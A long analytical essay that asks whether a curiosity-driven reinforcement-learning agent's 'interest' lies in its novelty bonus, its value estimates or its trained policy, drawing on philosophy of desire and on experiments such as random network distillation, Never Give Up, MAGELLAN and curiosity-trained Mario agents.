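The word "reward" makes the case for the bonus module look stronger than it is. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder conflates two meanings of the word. Psychologists use it for whatever makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done, while in ordinary speech a reward is something a person deserves or has knowingly worked for. Schroeder argues that the science of reinforcement explains what reward is, and that to be rewarded is to get something one desires, so the science also explains what desire is. This doesn't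 follow if "reward" changes meaning between the two premises. In a reinforcement-learning program, only the psychologists' meaning clearly applies.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". His argument concerns algorithms that adjust a policy directly, such as actor-critic methods. He imagines a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led the robot to put it there, such as a rule to grab any trash in view. These computations are about trash and need not involve reward. If the robot later learns that pressing a button produces reward, it has no particular reason to press it.

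Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that seek it. Evolution selected for animals that pass on their genes, yet people mostly pursue other things. Selection also favours whatever goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, training an agent to reach the goal trains it just as much to reach red objects. Similarly, the two-door agent's least familiar room, the workshop, is also on the right, so a policy of always turning right would earn the same bonuses.

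A defender of the reward theory can accept much of this. The theory implies that the agent wants whatever the bonus module treats as a reward, but it doesn't imply that the agent wants the bonus itself, any more than it implies that Juan wants dopamine. Turner's button doesn't count against that. The theory does conflict with his further claim that a reward function doesn't automatically describe the trained agent's values. If an agent has learned only to turn right, the reward theory implies that it wants novelty as long as its bonus module is working. On Turner's view, we have to look at what training has built into the network, which in this case includes nothing about novelty. Turner's approach fits our definition better, because an interest-like state has to influence what the agent does now.

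Turner's argument has limits. Some algorithms that keep a table of values are mathematically guaranteed to find the most rewarding behaviour eventually. Turner doubts that this matters in the real world, because an agent would have to try everything, including things that would destroy it. But an agent can try everything in a building with four rooms, so a value-based agent there could follow the bonus closely. In a later essay, Turner also withdraws one of his reasons for doubting that trained systems will seek reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it. This doesn't affect a game-playing agent that starts with random parameters, because it has no such thoughts to strengthen.

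Another possibility is that reward is evidence about what matters. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, points out that in textbook reinforcement learning, reward both teaches the agent and is what the agent should maximize. He thinks different things do these two jobs in people and animals. On his view, the mind is trying to obtain something he calls basic value, and reward signals are evidence about where to find it. He compares this to sight, where light on the retina updates our estimate of how far away a tree is, not an estimate of the light itself.

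Treating reward signals as evidence would explain why we can correct our wants by thinking. In his example, someone wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories and then wants it less. It would also explain why a sensible person might refuse a button that produces endless reward signals, since those signals would be misleading. If the same were true of a curious agent, the bonus module would be more like an eye than a desire. It would detect signs that there is something to learn, and the wanting would be in whatever used those signs.

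In an ordinary curiosity-driven agent, however, the bonus isn't evidence of anything else. De Font-Reaulx treats standard reinforcement learning as the special case in which the signal is itself the target. A person who realises that a television is showing static can stop expecting to discover anything. The agent can't discount its bonus like this, because it has no separate idea of learning to check the bonus against. De Font-Reaulx also shows that, under certain conditions, temporal difference learning finds the right values if the signals are accurate on average, but fails if they are systematically misleading, such as when the target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. If learning is what matters, a bonus for surprise is misleading in the same way in the alarm environment.

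### The bonus arrives after the action

Even with these replies, the bonus still arrives only after the action, and in most agents the policy never receives it. The policy's inability to observe the bonus doesn't defeat the case for it, since a hungry child doesn't observe her blood sugar either, yet it has a lot to do with why she reaches for a roll. On Schroeder's account, what she wants for its own sake is for her body to keep its blood sugar and similar quantities at the right levels, and she wants the roll only as a means to this. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this a stretch, and it does seem more natural to say that she just wants the roll. Likewise, if the agent wants anything, the workshop is a better candidate than a quantity that only its bonus module can measure.

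A defender could also say that the bonus module carries a standing desire, which doesn't have to be active when the agent chooses. This is probably the best use of the reward theory here. While training continues, the module keeps the agent responsive to new things in general, which resembles a lasting interest more than a momentary one. But a standing desire has to become active to guide anyone, and Pober argues that the original theory fails here because the brain responds to a reward only after receiving it, which is too late to be what moves us to seek it.

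Pober illustrates the problem with Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Since her brain treats them as a reward, the original theory seems to imply that she had wanted them all along. By the same reasoning, an agent that has never discovered the building's cellar already wants to be there, because the cellar would earn a larger bonus than any other room. A defender can say that Marge wanted something more general, such as anything that tastes like chicken, and didn't know that frog legs would qualify. The agent could likewise want new rooms in general. If so, the bonus module doesn't give it an interest in this particular workshop.

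Pober's own solution is to identify desires with the reward system's predictions. He cites an experiment in which monkeys learned to press a lever for apple juice when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine cells responded to the juice. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells responded to the light, before the juice arrived. On his revised theory, wanting the juice consists of this expectation of reward.

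Arpaly and Schroeder rejected this idea because predictions can be true or false and desires can't. Pober answers that a belief and a desire can have the same content and differ in what we do with them. Suppose he believes that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also wants it to be. If he wakes to a grey sky, he should give up the belief, but if he had a machine that controlled the weather, the desire would be a reason to use it. A prediction of reward could work as a desire if it guided action. The two-door agent has such a prediction before it moves, in its estimate that the right door is worth 0.55.

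## The case for value estimates that anticipate novelty

The estimate of 0.55 combines two bonuses the agent has yet to receive, a small one for the corridor and a larger one for the workshop behind it. The agent has this estimate while still in front of the doors, when the bonus module has nothing to measure. If interest is what draws someone towards a thing she hasn't learned about yet, an estimate of future novelty looks like a better candidate for interest than a bonus that arrives afterwards.

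### How a bonus spreads backwards

The agent learns these estimates one step at a time. Suppose they all start at 0 and every run ends in the workshop or the store. The first time the agent walks from the corridor into the workshop, the temporal difference rule raises the value of the corridor. The right door gains nothing from the workshop on that visit, because the agent updated the door's estimate one step earlier, when the corridor still had no value. On the next visit the corridor already has a positive value, so the door's estimate rises further. If the workshop's bonus stayed at 0.5, the corridor's value would settle at 0.5 and the door's at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

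In the corridor, then, the agent's estimate is 0.5, although entering the corridor earned it a bonus of only 0.1 because it knows the corridor well. The higher estimate is for the room behind the next door, and it explains why the agent walks on.

The figure of 0.5 assumes that the estimate already matches the bonus, which would take more than four visits. If the agent earned bonuses of 1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.5 on its four entries into the workshop, a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the corridor's estimated value from 0 to only 0.23. Many agents narrow this gap by storing their experience and learning from it repeatedly.

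### A slow response to familiarity

The estimates are also slow to fall. Suppose an engineer changes the workshop's count from 4 to 400, so that the bonus for entering drops at once to 1/√400, or 0.05. The agent's estimate for the corridor is still 0.5. It walks into the workshop, receives 0.05 and makes one update:

0.5 + 0.1 × (0.05 − 0.5) = 0.455

The estimate has lost only 9% of its value, though the bonus module already scores the workshop as thoroughly familiar. Each further visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the corridor's estimate and its target. The right door's estimate falls even more slowly because it follows the corridor's. The agent would therefore go back about 35 times before the right door's estimate dropped below the left door's 0.19.

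During those visits the workshop yields smaller bonuses than the value estimate predicts, and a value-based agent follows the estimate. This is good evidence that the estimate is the state that guides such an agent. But the estimate responds to familiarity only indirectly. It falls because the bonuses keep coming in below it, and only as fast as the learning rate allows. If the engineer stopped all learning after the first of those visits, the corridor's estimate would stay at 0.455.

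Bonuses seldom drop so suddenly in real training, but they do keep shrinking while the estimates lag behind. In *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, Morere and Ramos list several resulting problems. The agent needs more data because its learning target keeps changing, it tends to explore too much, and it may get stuck going back and forth between neighbouring situations.

The value estimate is a more plausible place to locate interest than the bonus module when the agent has never discovered a place. The original reward theory of desire seemed to imply that the agent already wanted to be in a cellar it knew nothing about. An agent that keeps its values in a table has no entry for the cellar, so nothing draws it there. An agent with a neural network might be drawn to the cellar door on first seeing it, if similar doors have led to new rooms before. Both agents are attracted only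 by what they have some basis for expecting, which is closer to how we think of interest.

### Separate estimates for novelty and points

A single value estimate mixes novelty with profit. A door worth 0.55 might lead to unfamiliar rooms, to a small prize or to some of each. Burda and colleagues, who use a network's error in copying a random network as the bonus, separate the two. Their agent is an actor-critic one, and its critic has two outputs, called heads. One head predicts the return from game points and the other predicts the return from bonuses. The full estimate is the sum:

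V = V_E + V_I

The split is possible because a return is a sum, so the agent can add up points and bonuses separately and then combine the totals. Burda and colleagues wanted it because they thought the two returns should treat the end of a game differently. They imagine a player, Alice, attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. If she fails, she has to start again, which is tedious, but the room will still be there. If her return from novelty stopped at "game over", failing would seem to rule out all further discoveries, and she would become too cautious. So V_I also counts bonuses from later games. V_E can't safely do the same with points, because the agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this forever.

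The heads can also discount future rewards at different rates. In the best settings, the discount factor was 0.999 for points and 0.99 for bonuses, so a point 100 steps away keeps 90% of its value, while a bonus at that distance keeps 37%.

A single head did slightly better than two when both returns stopped at the end of the game. Burda and colleagues had also expected separate heads to make learning easier, since a game's rules for awarding points stay the same while the bonus keeps changing. Letting the bonuses continue across games, which requires two heads, helped the agent find more rooms.

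V_I is relevant to where interest resides mainly because it leaves out the score. An interest-like state must not depend on external reward, and a head that predicts only bonuses meets this condition more clearly than one that combines bonuses and score. But V_I belongs to a critic, so it helps train the policy and never chooses an action.

Morere and Ramos use a similar estimate directly in choosing actions. Their agent learns one value, Q, from the task's reward and another, U, from the bonus, and chooses actions by comparing Q + κU. The weight κ applies when the agent chooses, not while it learns. Suppose the store behind the left door also contains a prize of 1 point. The left door has a Q of 0.9 and a U of 0.19, and the right door has a Q of 0 and a U of 0.55. With κ at 1, the agent goes left, by 1.09 to 0.55, and with κ at 3, it goes right, by 1.65 to 1.47. Setting κ to 0 ends exploration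 immediately, without retraining, even though the agent still has U.

An agent can also learn to anticipate novelty without ever acting on it. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) trained value-based agents on seven Atari games. The agents switch between pursuing points and pursuing novelty, sometimes in the middle of a game, and have a separate head that estimates the value of novelty. For comparison, they also trained a version that pursues only points. It has the same head, trained in the same way, but training the head serves only to help shape the rest of the network. Even perfectly accurate predictions from this head wouldn't be interest-like, because they don't influence the agent's current actions.

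### Dancing with skulls

The behaviour that looks most like interest in these experiments comes from the agent with two value heads. Burda and colleagues noticed that once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, according to V_E, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!.

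"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that the agent meets dangerous situations rarely compared with safe ones, because they are hard to reach and survive. Its predictor network therefore gets little practice on them, and the bonus stays high. On this explanation, the dance is directed at the skull and doesn't depend on points. It is less clear whether the dance fades. An agent that "settles into" jumping over a skull may be slow to learn about it, or small variations between jumps may keep the prediction error up indefinitely, much as white noise would.

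The observation doesn't show that the interest resides in V_I. The agent was still receiving the bonus, which may have been sustaining the dance. Even if the dance had continued after the bonus stopped, that wouldn't show that V_I was responsible, because the policy chooses the jumps and would choose the same ones if an engineer deleted both value heads. Burda and colleagues also describe the dance only from watching the agent play. We would learn much more by measuring how often the agent jumped with the bonus on and then off.

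### Never Give Up

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues allow a stronger case, because their agent is value-based and they changed what it anticipates without changing its parameters. They wanted a bonus that would never run out, because with most bonuses a room that has lost its novelty stops attracting the agent, even if there is more to find beyond it.

Their bonus is the product of two factors. The first measures novelty within the current game. The agent stores a description of each screen it has seen since the game began, compares each new screen with the most similar entries, and earns more the less alike they are. This memory is empty at the start of every game, so the agent can again earn a large bonus for a room it has visited thousands of times. The second factor uses random network distillation to measure novelty over the agent's whole training. It ranges from 1 to 5 and falls towards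 1 as the game becomes familiar.

One test gave the agent no task reward and used a single weight on the bonus. The maze was 21 by 21 squares and new in every run, and its wall fragments changed colour at random at every step. The trained agent followed each branch as far as it could, then backtracked, often for a few dozen steps, until it reached somewhere unexplored. An agent trained on random network distillation alone learned to avoid hitting the walls, which ended the run, but it didn't explore in this way because the changing colours made every screen look new, so it could earn the bonus without going anywhere.

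When the agent backtracks, it crosses squares that earn very little because it has already visited them. It gives up small bonuses nearby for larger ones several dozen steps away. It can't be using values stored for particular squares, since it has never seen this maze before, so its estimates have to depend on what it sees and remembers during the run. The network has recurrent connections for this purpose, and it receives its previous action and the latest rewards, including the bonus, as inputs.

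Because the bonus never vanishes, it always affects behaviour. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that exploration is now part of the value function and so "cannot be easily turned off".

Their solution is to learn a family of value functions with one network, Q(x, a, β), where x is what the agent observes, a is an action and β is the weight on the bonus. In the full agent, β takes 32 values from 0 to 0.3, and an extra input to the network specifies which one to use. The estimates anticipate both points and novelty at β = 0.3, but only points at β = 0. The agent turns exploration off by acting on Q(x, a, 0), and all the scores that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report for the full agent come from this setting. It averaged 19.6 at Pong, compared with −9.4 for the version with a single policy. In Pitfall! it explored an average of 46 rooms per game and crossed 14 before it got its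 first reward.

They also ran the same trained agents with β at 0.3 and compared the results with those at β = 0. In Pitfall! and Beam Rider, the two settings produced very different behaviour. In Q*bert and many other games, they produced nearly the same scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, the exploratory setting scored higher, because the second level requires many steps that bring no reward for a long time, and the agents hadn't learned to give those steps high value estimates at β = 0.

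The results for Pitfall! and Beam Rider are the best evidence in this group of experiments that anticipated novelty guides action. Both settings use the same learned parameters, so further training can't explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate novelty, because each β has its own discount, from 0.997 at β = 0 to 0.99 at β = 0.3, and the exploratory setting therefore also gives less weight to distant rewards. And the agent's policy is just to take the action with the highest estimate, so the experiment can't show that the interest is in the estimates rather than the policy.

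Setting β to 0 does not remove every trace of curiosity either. The full agent scored 533 at Breakout, while a similar agent that never had a bonus scored 838. The full agent also did worse at Beam Rider. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that features the network learned because of the bonus still interfere slightly with its estimates for points.

### Why interest might be anticipation

The philosophical argument for the value estimate starts from the timing of interest. A woman can be interested in a locked workshop before she gets in, and her interest weakens once she has looked round properly. Her interest could therefore consist of expecting to find out what is inside, as long as the expectation moves her to act, but it can't consist of the satisfaction of finding out, which comes afterwards. In a curiosity-driven agent, the nearest thing to this expectation is a learned prediction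 of bonuses.

Some psychologists explain human curiosity in a similar way. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* describes a "reward-anticipation account", on which knowledge is rewarding and curiosity is the motivation to get that reward. When people get the answer, they compare the reward they feel with the one they expected, and adjust their expectations for next time. Temporal difference learning makes the same comparison. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* cites evidence from Liquin and Lombrozo that people become curious partly because they notice a gap in their knowledge and partly because they expect further exploration to teach them something.

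Murayama (2022), in *A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition*, extends this idea to lasting interest. On his account, gaining knowledge is a reward and, like other rewards, reinforces the behavior that led to it, which here is seeking information. He argues that this process can strengthen itself over long periods, and in a later talk, *Knowledge as a sustainable source of internal rewards*, he describes it as a feedback loop that can turn momentary curiosity into an enduring inclination to learn. *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest* describes the steps. A person anticipates the value of some information, gets it, registers how far it differed from what she expected, and revises her expectations, and many repetitions of this produce a stable interest.

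Murayama's account fits learned value better than it fits the bonus. Someone with a lasting interest in astronomy has learned to expect that finding things out about the sky is worth the effort, and this expectation survives after any particular question has lost its appeal. A network that has learned to value unfamiliar doorways would have a similar expectation. But the two-door agent's exploration doesn't reinforce itself, because every visit makes the building more familiar and lowers the bonuses, whereas someone who learns about astronomy often finds more to ask. The framework is also mainly about how interest develops, so it supports the view that learned value helps produce interest, but the interest itself could still be something else.

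A more direct argument comes from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He imagines an agent called DEDRA, who acts on her desires, and a demon who sees the reward and edits those desires. If DEDRA has 10 points of desire for something that turns out to bring a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire. It doesn't understand the world, so it follows simple rules, such as adjusting her desire for whatever she was thinking about at the time. The demon represents the learning algorithm, and DEDRA's desires represent the agent's learned predictions of reward. A person's desires can change in the same way, as when someone's favorite ice cream gradually changes from chocolate to strawberry.

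On this view, the bonus module helps shape the agent's interests but does not contain them. The reward theory of desire implies that the copied policy wants nothing, because it was copied without the reward system. To decide whether the copy wants anything, Byrnes would instead consider whether it still has the learned predictions and acts on them.

Byrnes also explains why an agent needn't come to want reward itself. A child learns early that candy predicts certain rewards. Later she may learn that some signal in her brain predicts them just as well, but because candy already predicts them, there is no surprise left to make her want the signal. Similarly, once the two-door agent has learned to expect a bonus from the workshop, nothing makes it value the bonus instead of the workshop.

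Byrnes's argument is about agents that plan with a learned model of the world and predict both the next step's reward and the longer-term return. The two-door agent has no such model and only compares stored numbers. His argument still partly applies to it, because its estimates determine which door it chooses, and he counts as a desire anything inside an agent that leads it to do one thing rather than another.

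### Three difficulties

In an actor-critic agent, the critic trains the policy but never chooses actions, so V_I is at most a cause of the agent's interest. A defender can restrict the claim to value-based agents. This restriction isn't arbitrary, because functionalism allows the same state to have different realizers in different systems. She might add that an actor-critic policy could learn to anticipate novelty itself while training against the critic. That may be true, but it would put the interest in the policy.

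The estimate is also a single number, which can't by itself show what an interest is about. If the hall had the same value as the corridor, the two numbers alone wouldn't distinguish an interest in the store from an interest in the workshop. But the agent has a function that assigns these numbers to situations and actions, so the 0.5 is tied to going from this corridor into the next room. If bonuses in the workshop fall and the corridor's estimate later falls too, while a change in the store has no effect on it, the estimate concerns the workshop. This gives the state an object in the undemanding sense of something it directs the agent towards. It doesn't give the agent a question about the workshop, such as what the machines are for.

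The remaining difficulty is that value may be only instrumental. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses reward to represent what someone wants for its own sake, and value to represent the rewards she anticipates, so the means of getting what she wants also have value. A woman who dislikes the taste of vegetables may still choose them over ice cream for her health. The right door seems similar. It has a high value because of where it leads, and we would not say that the agent is interested in the door.

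Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy use an example to show how much the distinction can matter. An agent starts in a common situation, passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward, after which it must wait a long time before it can try again. If the goal's reward is 100 and the wait is about 1,000 steps, repeating the whole trip yields an average reward of about 0.1 per step. Now suppose someone mistakenly gives the stepping stone a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. The agent does best by this faulty measure if it stays on the stepping stone forever, although its true reward there is −1 at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of reward with value has this effect when the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

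A curious agent could make the same mistake. If it got a bonus just for being about to learn something, it might stand in the corridor and never open the workshop. So a high value estimate isn't always an interest in the situation it belongs to. The estimate for the right door is better understood as an interest in the workshop that makes the agent willing to use the door, just as a reader's interest in an ending makes her willing to turn pages. This difficulty mostly disappears at the last step, because the value of entering the workshop is the expected bonus for entering it.

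The mark in our definition concerns outside payoff, such as points or food. The bonus isn't an outside payoff, so a critic can't rule out interest by saying that even the workshop is only a means to the bonus. A prediction that includes points is a problem, since an agent might value a strange room because strange rooms have often contained treasure. Separate estimates such as V_I and U avoid this.

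### Predicting learning itself

Even a perfect estimate of future bonuses is only as good as the bonus it predicts. If the bonus rewards surprise, an agent that looks further ahead will just plan a longer route to the white noise. A count bonus has another fault, which is that it is always largest for whatever the agent knows least about, while people tend to be most curious about things that are neither unknown nor too familiar. *The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) traces this pattern to the pursuit of learning progress, the rate at which someone is getting better at something. We make little progress on what we have mastered or on what is still far beyond us.

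An agent could therefore try to predict its learning progress directly. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) did this for an agent built on a small language model. In its text-only world, Little-Zoo, the agent gets a list of the objects present and an instruction, such as to grasp something or to grow a plant or an animal. Growing a lion takes a long chain of steps that includes growing plants, so it is impossible without water. In the experiments, 80% of the goals were impossible and only 0.1% involved carnivores, so an agent that chose goals at random would waste most of its time.

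MAGELLAN is a second copy of the language model, which learns to predict how likely the agent is to succeed at a given goal. It trains on the results of recent attempts. The program also keeps old versions of its parameters, so it can compute what the prediction would have been some time ago. The estimate of learning progress is the size of the difference:

progress on goal g = |C_now(g) − C_before(g)|

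where C is the predicted chance of success. If the agent's chance of growing a plant has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, its progress is 0.3. For a goal it mastered long ago, with a chance that has stayed at 0.95, progress is 0, and so it is for an impossible goal whose chance has stayed at 0. The agent then picks its next goal in proportion to these figures, apart from a share of random choices that falls from 100% to 20% during training.

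With 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts, the agent learned to succeed at least 90% of the time in every category. No other method did so without being given the categories in advance, although one that was given them learned faster. MAGELLAN could also predict success at goals the agent had never tried, with an average error of 0.11. A method that tracked each goal separately had no information about new goals and had an average error of 0.53. When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals while the agent was learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, and the agent kept practising carnivore goals.

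This comes closer to our definition than any estimate based on novelty. The state has a definite object, such as growing a lion. It influences which goal the agent takes up next, and it fades when the agent masters the goal or stops making progress on it. It also doesn't favour goals just because they bring reward. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each success, but it isn't drawn to a goal at which it always succeeds, because its progress there is 0.

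The fit is still imperfect. MAGELLAN uses past progress as a proxy for future progress, which Gaven and colleagues say is impractical to compute directly. A goal that the agent is about to make rapid progress on may therefore not attract it yet, and when progress is 0 everywhere, the estimate gives no guidance. The formula also ignores the direction of change, so a skill that the agent is forgetting attracts it as much as one it is acquiring. That makes sense for a training programme, which should revisit lost skills, but it is less clear that we find things interesting because we are getting worse at them.

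MAGELLAN is also not a value estimate in the strict sense, since it doesn't add up rewards over future steps. It guides the agent only between attempts, when it helps select a goal such as "grow lion". A separately trained policy chooses every action during the attempt.

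## The case for the trained policy

An engineer can copy an actor-critic agent's policy to another machine without the critic or the bonus module. If the copy is interested in anything, that interest has to be in the policy.

### What the policy keeps

An actor-critic version of the two-door agent could make do with one stored number for each door, its preference for that door. A softmax rule turns the preferences into probabilities:

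P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h_right − h_left)/T))

Here h is the preference for a door and T is the temperature. At a high temperature the agent picks almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the door it prefers. Suppose that after training the preferences equal the values of the doors, 0.55 for the right and 0.19 for the left. With T at 0.1, the agent takes the right door 97.3% of the time.

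The engineer now freezes the policy and raises the workshop's visit count from 4 to 400. This lowers the right door's value to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, less than the left door's 0.19, and a policy that matched these values would go right 39% of the time. The frozen policy still goes right 97.3% of the time, and would at any visit count, because its choice depends only on the difference between two stored numbers. That difference contains no information about rooms, visits or bonuses.

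Quite different training could have produced the same numbers. A twin agent with no bonus module would learn an identical policy in a building where the right door leads to points worth 0.55 and the left door to points worth 0.19. Nobody could tell from the two policies which agent was trained on novelty and which on points. This is a problem for locating interest in the policy alone, because an interest-like state must not depend on outside reward, and here only the agent's history shows whether it did.

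Still, a simple argument supports the policy. An interest-like state has to influence what the agent does now. During evaluation, a frozen actor-critic agent's actions depend only on what it observes, the policy's parameters, any memory the policy network keeps of the run, and chance. So any interest-like state the agent has must be in the policy, including its memory. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, reason similarly about language models. A model's reply depends on its parameters, the text in its context and chance, so the parameters or the text must carry any state it is in.

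The argument shows where interest would reside if the agent had any, but leaves open whether it does. It also doesn't rule out that a value-based agent's interest would reside in its value estimates, since these still determine its actions after training.

### Mario on unfamiliar levels

To test what a curiosity-trained policy does in new places, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Level 1 of the video game Super Mario Bros. with the curiosity bonus as its only reward. The agent learned to dodge and kill enemies and got more than 30% of the way through the level. They suggest that it had to survive to keep earning bonuses, because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon stops surprising it.

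They then tried the policy on Levels 2 and 3, both unchanged and after further training on the new level, still on curiosity alone. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on each level. The table gives the mean distance each agent covered, with the standard error. On Level 1, the policy's mean distance was 711 ± 59.3 after 1.5 million iterations of training there.

| Policy | Level 2 | Level 3 |
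|---|---|---|
| Trained on Level 1, run unchanged | 31.9 ± 4.2 | 319.3 ± 9.7 |
| Trained on Level 1, then for 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 ± 37.9 | 97.5 ± 17.4 |
| Trained only on the new level, for 1.5 million iterations | 399.7 ± 22.5 | 11.8 ± 3.3 |
| Trained only on the new level, for longer | 455.5 ± 33.4 (3.5 million) | 42.2 ± 6.4 (5 million) |

The unchanged policy made almost no progress on Level 2, but on Level 3 it went much further than agents that had trained there for 5 million iterations. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to how the levels look, since Levels 1 and 3 take place in daylight and Level 2 at night. Level 3 has different structures and enemies from Level 1, so the policy can't have been replaying a memorised route, but the screens were apparently similar enough for its training to carry over.

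Further training had opposite effects on the two levels. On Level 2 it raised the mean distance from 31.9 to 466, slightly better than agents trained there from scratch for 3.5 million iterations, though the gap is well within the margin of error. On Level 3 it cut the distance from 319.3 to 97.5. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent came to a point it couldn't get past. It had already learned about everything before that point, so it had almost no bonus to learn from, and its policy slowly degenerated. They call this "vaguely analogous to boredom".

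"Vaguely" is the right word because someone who is bored with a game can still play it, whereas this agent may have forgotten how. A shorter distance could mean that the agent has lost interest or that it has lost the skill. Testing the retrained policy on Level 1 would help to distinguish the two, because an agent that had only lost interest in Level 3 should still do well on Level 1.

The frozen policy can't get bored even in this vague sense. It would head for the same obstacle on its thousandth attempt just as it did on its first. The loss of enthusiasm, if that is what it was, happened only while the bonus module and learning updates were still running. The frozen policy's behaviour might still change within a single attempt, because its network includes 256 recurrent units that carry information from one step to the next. Pathak and colleagues don't report whether these units made the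 agent respond less to things it had already met.

It is also unclear how well the distances measure interest. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. Covering ground in Mario takes a lot of ability. For example, the agent may have to choose the same action up to 12 times in a row to jump a wide gap. A policy that had become good at running and jumping to the right would do well on Level 3 even if it were not drawn to anything unfamiliar. A better test of disposition would offer the agent two equally easy routes, one of them new.

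A second experiment, in Doom, has a similar limitation. An agent trained on one map by curiosity alone then learned a new map, with new wall textures and a reward for finding the vest, faster than an agent that started from scratch. The earlier training clearly helped, but the agent was still learning on the new map, so the result doesn't show what a frozen policy would do.

### Recent tests in new places

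*GeoExplorer* (Mi, Béchaz and colleagues, 2025) ran a frozen policy in places it had never visited. The agent is a simulated drone that searches an aerial photograph divided into 25 squares. It sees one square at a time and has ten moves to find a target, such as a building shown in a ground-level photograph. In training, but not during evaluation, it got a reward for moving closer to the target and a curiosity bonus, with a weight of 0.25, for squares that looked different from what its network had predicted.

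The bonus improved the frozen policy. On areas of Boston that it hadn't trained on, the agent found the target 73% of the time, averaged over five starting distances, against 67% for an otherwise identical agent trained without the bonus. The gain was largest on the longest routes, where success rose from 86% to 95%. In another test, on Swiss landmarks and landscapes unlike anything in the training photographs, the curious agent beat an earlier system by 77% to 63% at a distance of six squares. The earlier system had also never learned to predict what the next square would look like, so curiosity may not explain all of that difference.

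The curious policy also moved differently on short routes, where 31% of the squares it visited were in the central part of the area, compared with 20% for the earlier system. This suggests that the bonus left a lasting habit of looking around, but the agent was searching for a target, so it may have wandered only to find it. The bonus was also unusual for a curiosity bonus, because Mi and colleagues stopped training the prediction network before they trained the policy, so a given route earned the same bonus however often the agent took it.

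Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trained a policy on goals that the program set for itself instead of on a novelty bonus. A second policy searched for goals that would be hard for the first, and the program chose among those with a predicted failure rate between 10% and 90%. Only the first policy ran in the tests, with its parameters fixed, in small worlds of rooms and objects it hadn't trained on. Within 20 attempts, it reached more than twice as many goals as either random behaviour or a policy trained by an established method that rewards an agent for learning distinguishable skills.

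This policy bases its choices on a record of its earlier attempts and their rewards, so it can stop looking where it has found nothing. But it learned in training to search for whatever brings a reward, which is closer to looking for lost keys than to being curious about what is in the drawer. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) explicitly pursues this kind of curiosity. Its agent learns from many environments to gather only the information it needs for the task. The paper describes this as a form of "amortized exploration", in which the agent learns how to explore in advance and later uses what it learned.

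According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), work on intrinsic objectives directly measures exploration without rewards, tests how well that exploration transfers to later tasks after a separate training stage, or relies on mechanisms such as a memory that resets. A frozen policy could do well on the first two kinds of test without ever losing interest in anything.

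### How much the bonus changes the final policy

If the bonus leaves something like interest in the policy, agents trained with and without it should behave differently after training. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) measured this in MiniGrid, a set of simple maps on which an agent has to reach a goal or open doors. They chose maps that an agent can usually learn without a bonus, so that they could compare against ordinary behaviour. They trained ten actor-critic agents for each combination of map and method.

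They then ran the final policies for 5,000 steps on each of ten layouts and counted the steps each agent spent on every square. The divergence between two policies is

D = (1/N) × Σ |S(i,j) − S′(i,j)|

where N is 5,000, S(i,j) is the number of steps that the agent trained with a bonus spent on a square, and S′(i,j) is the number for the agent trained without one. Suppose a map had only two squares, and one agent spent 3,000 steps on the left square and 2,000 on the right, while the other did the reverse. The differences would add up to 2,000, and D would be 0.4. Policies that always spend the same time in the same places score 0, and policies that never share a square score 2.

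For agents trained with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the average divergence was 0.27 on an empty map, 0.31 on a map with a key and a locked door, 0.76 on a map with four rooms, and 0.77 on a map where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one. Half the divergence is the proportion of steps that the agents spent in different places, which ranged from about 14% to 39%. Agents with a visit-count bonus diverged by 0.40 to 0.62. Plots of where they went suggest they still strayed from the most direct routes at the end of training.

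These figures would be good evidence that a bonus leaves a lasting tendency if agents trained without a bonus all behaved alike. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues don't report the divergence between two such agents, and it could be large. On the map with the locked door and the one with the coloured doors, two of the ten agents without a bonus never learned the task properly. An agent that opens both doors will spend its time in different places from one that doesn't, whatever rewards they were trained on.

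The highest figure for the curiosity module, 0.77, is the most doubtful. It comes from the map with the coloured doors, where the weight on the bonus was only 0.000001 and success earned a reward of nearly 1. A bonus that small could still have mattered before the agent first succeeded, when it had no other reward, but it seems at least as likely that most of the 0.77 is ordinary variation between training runs.

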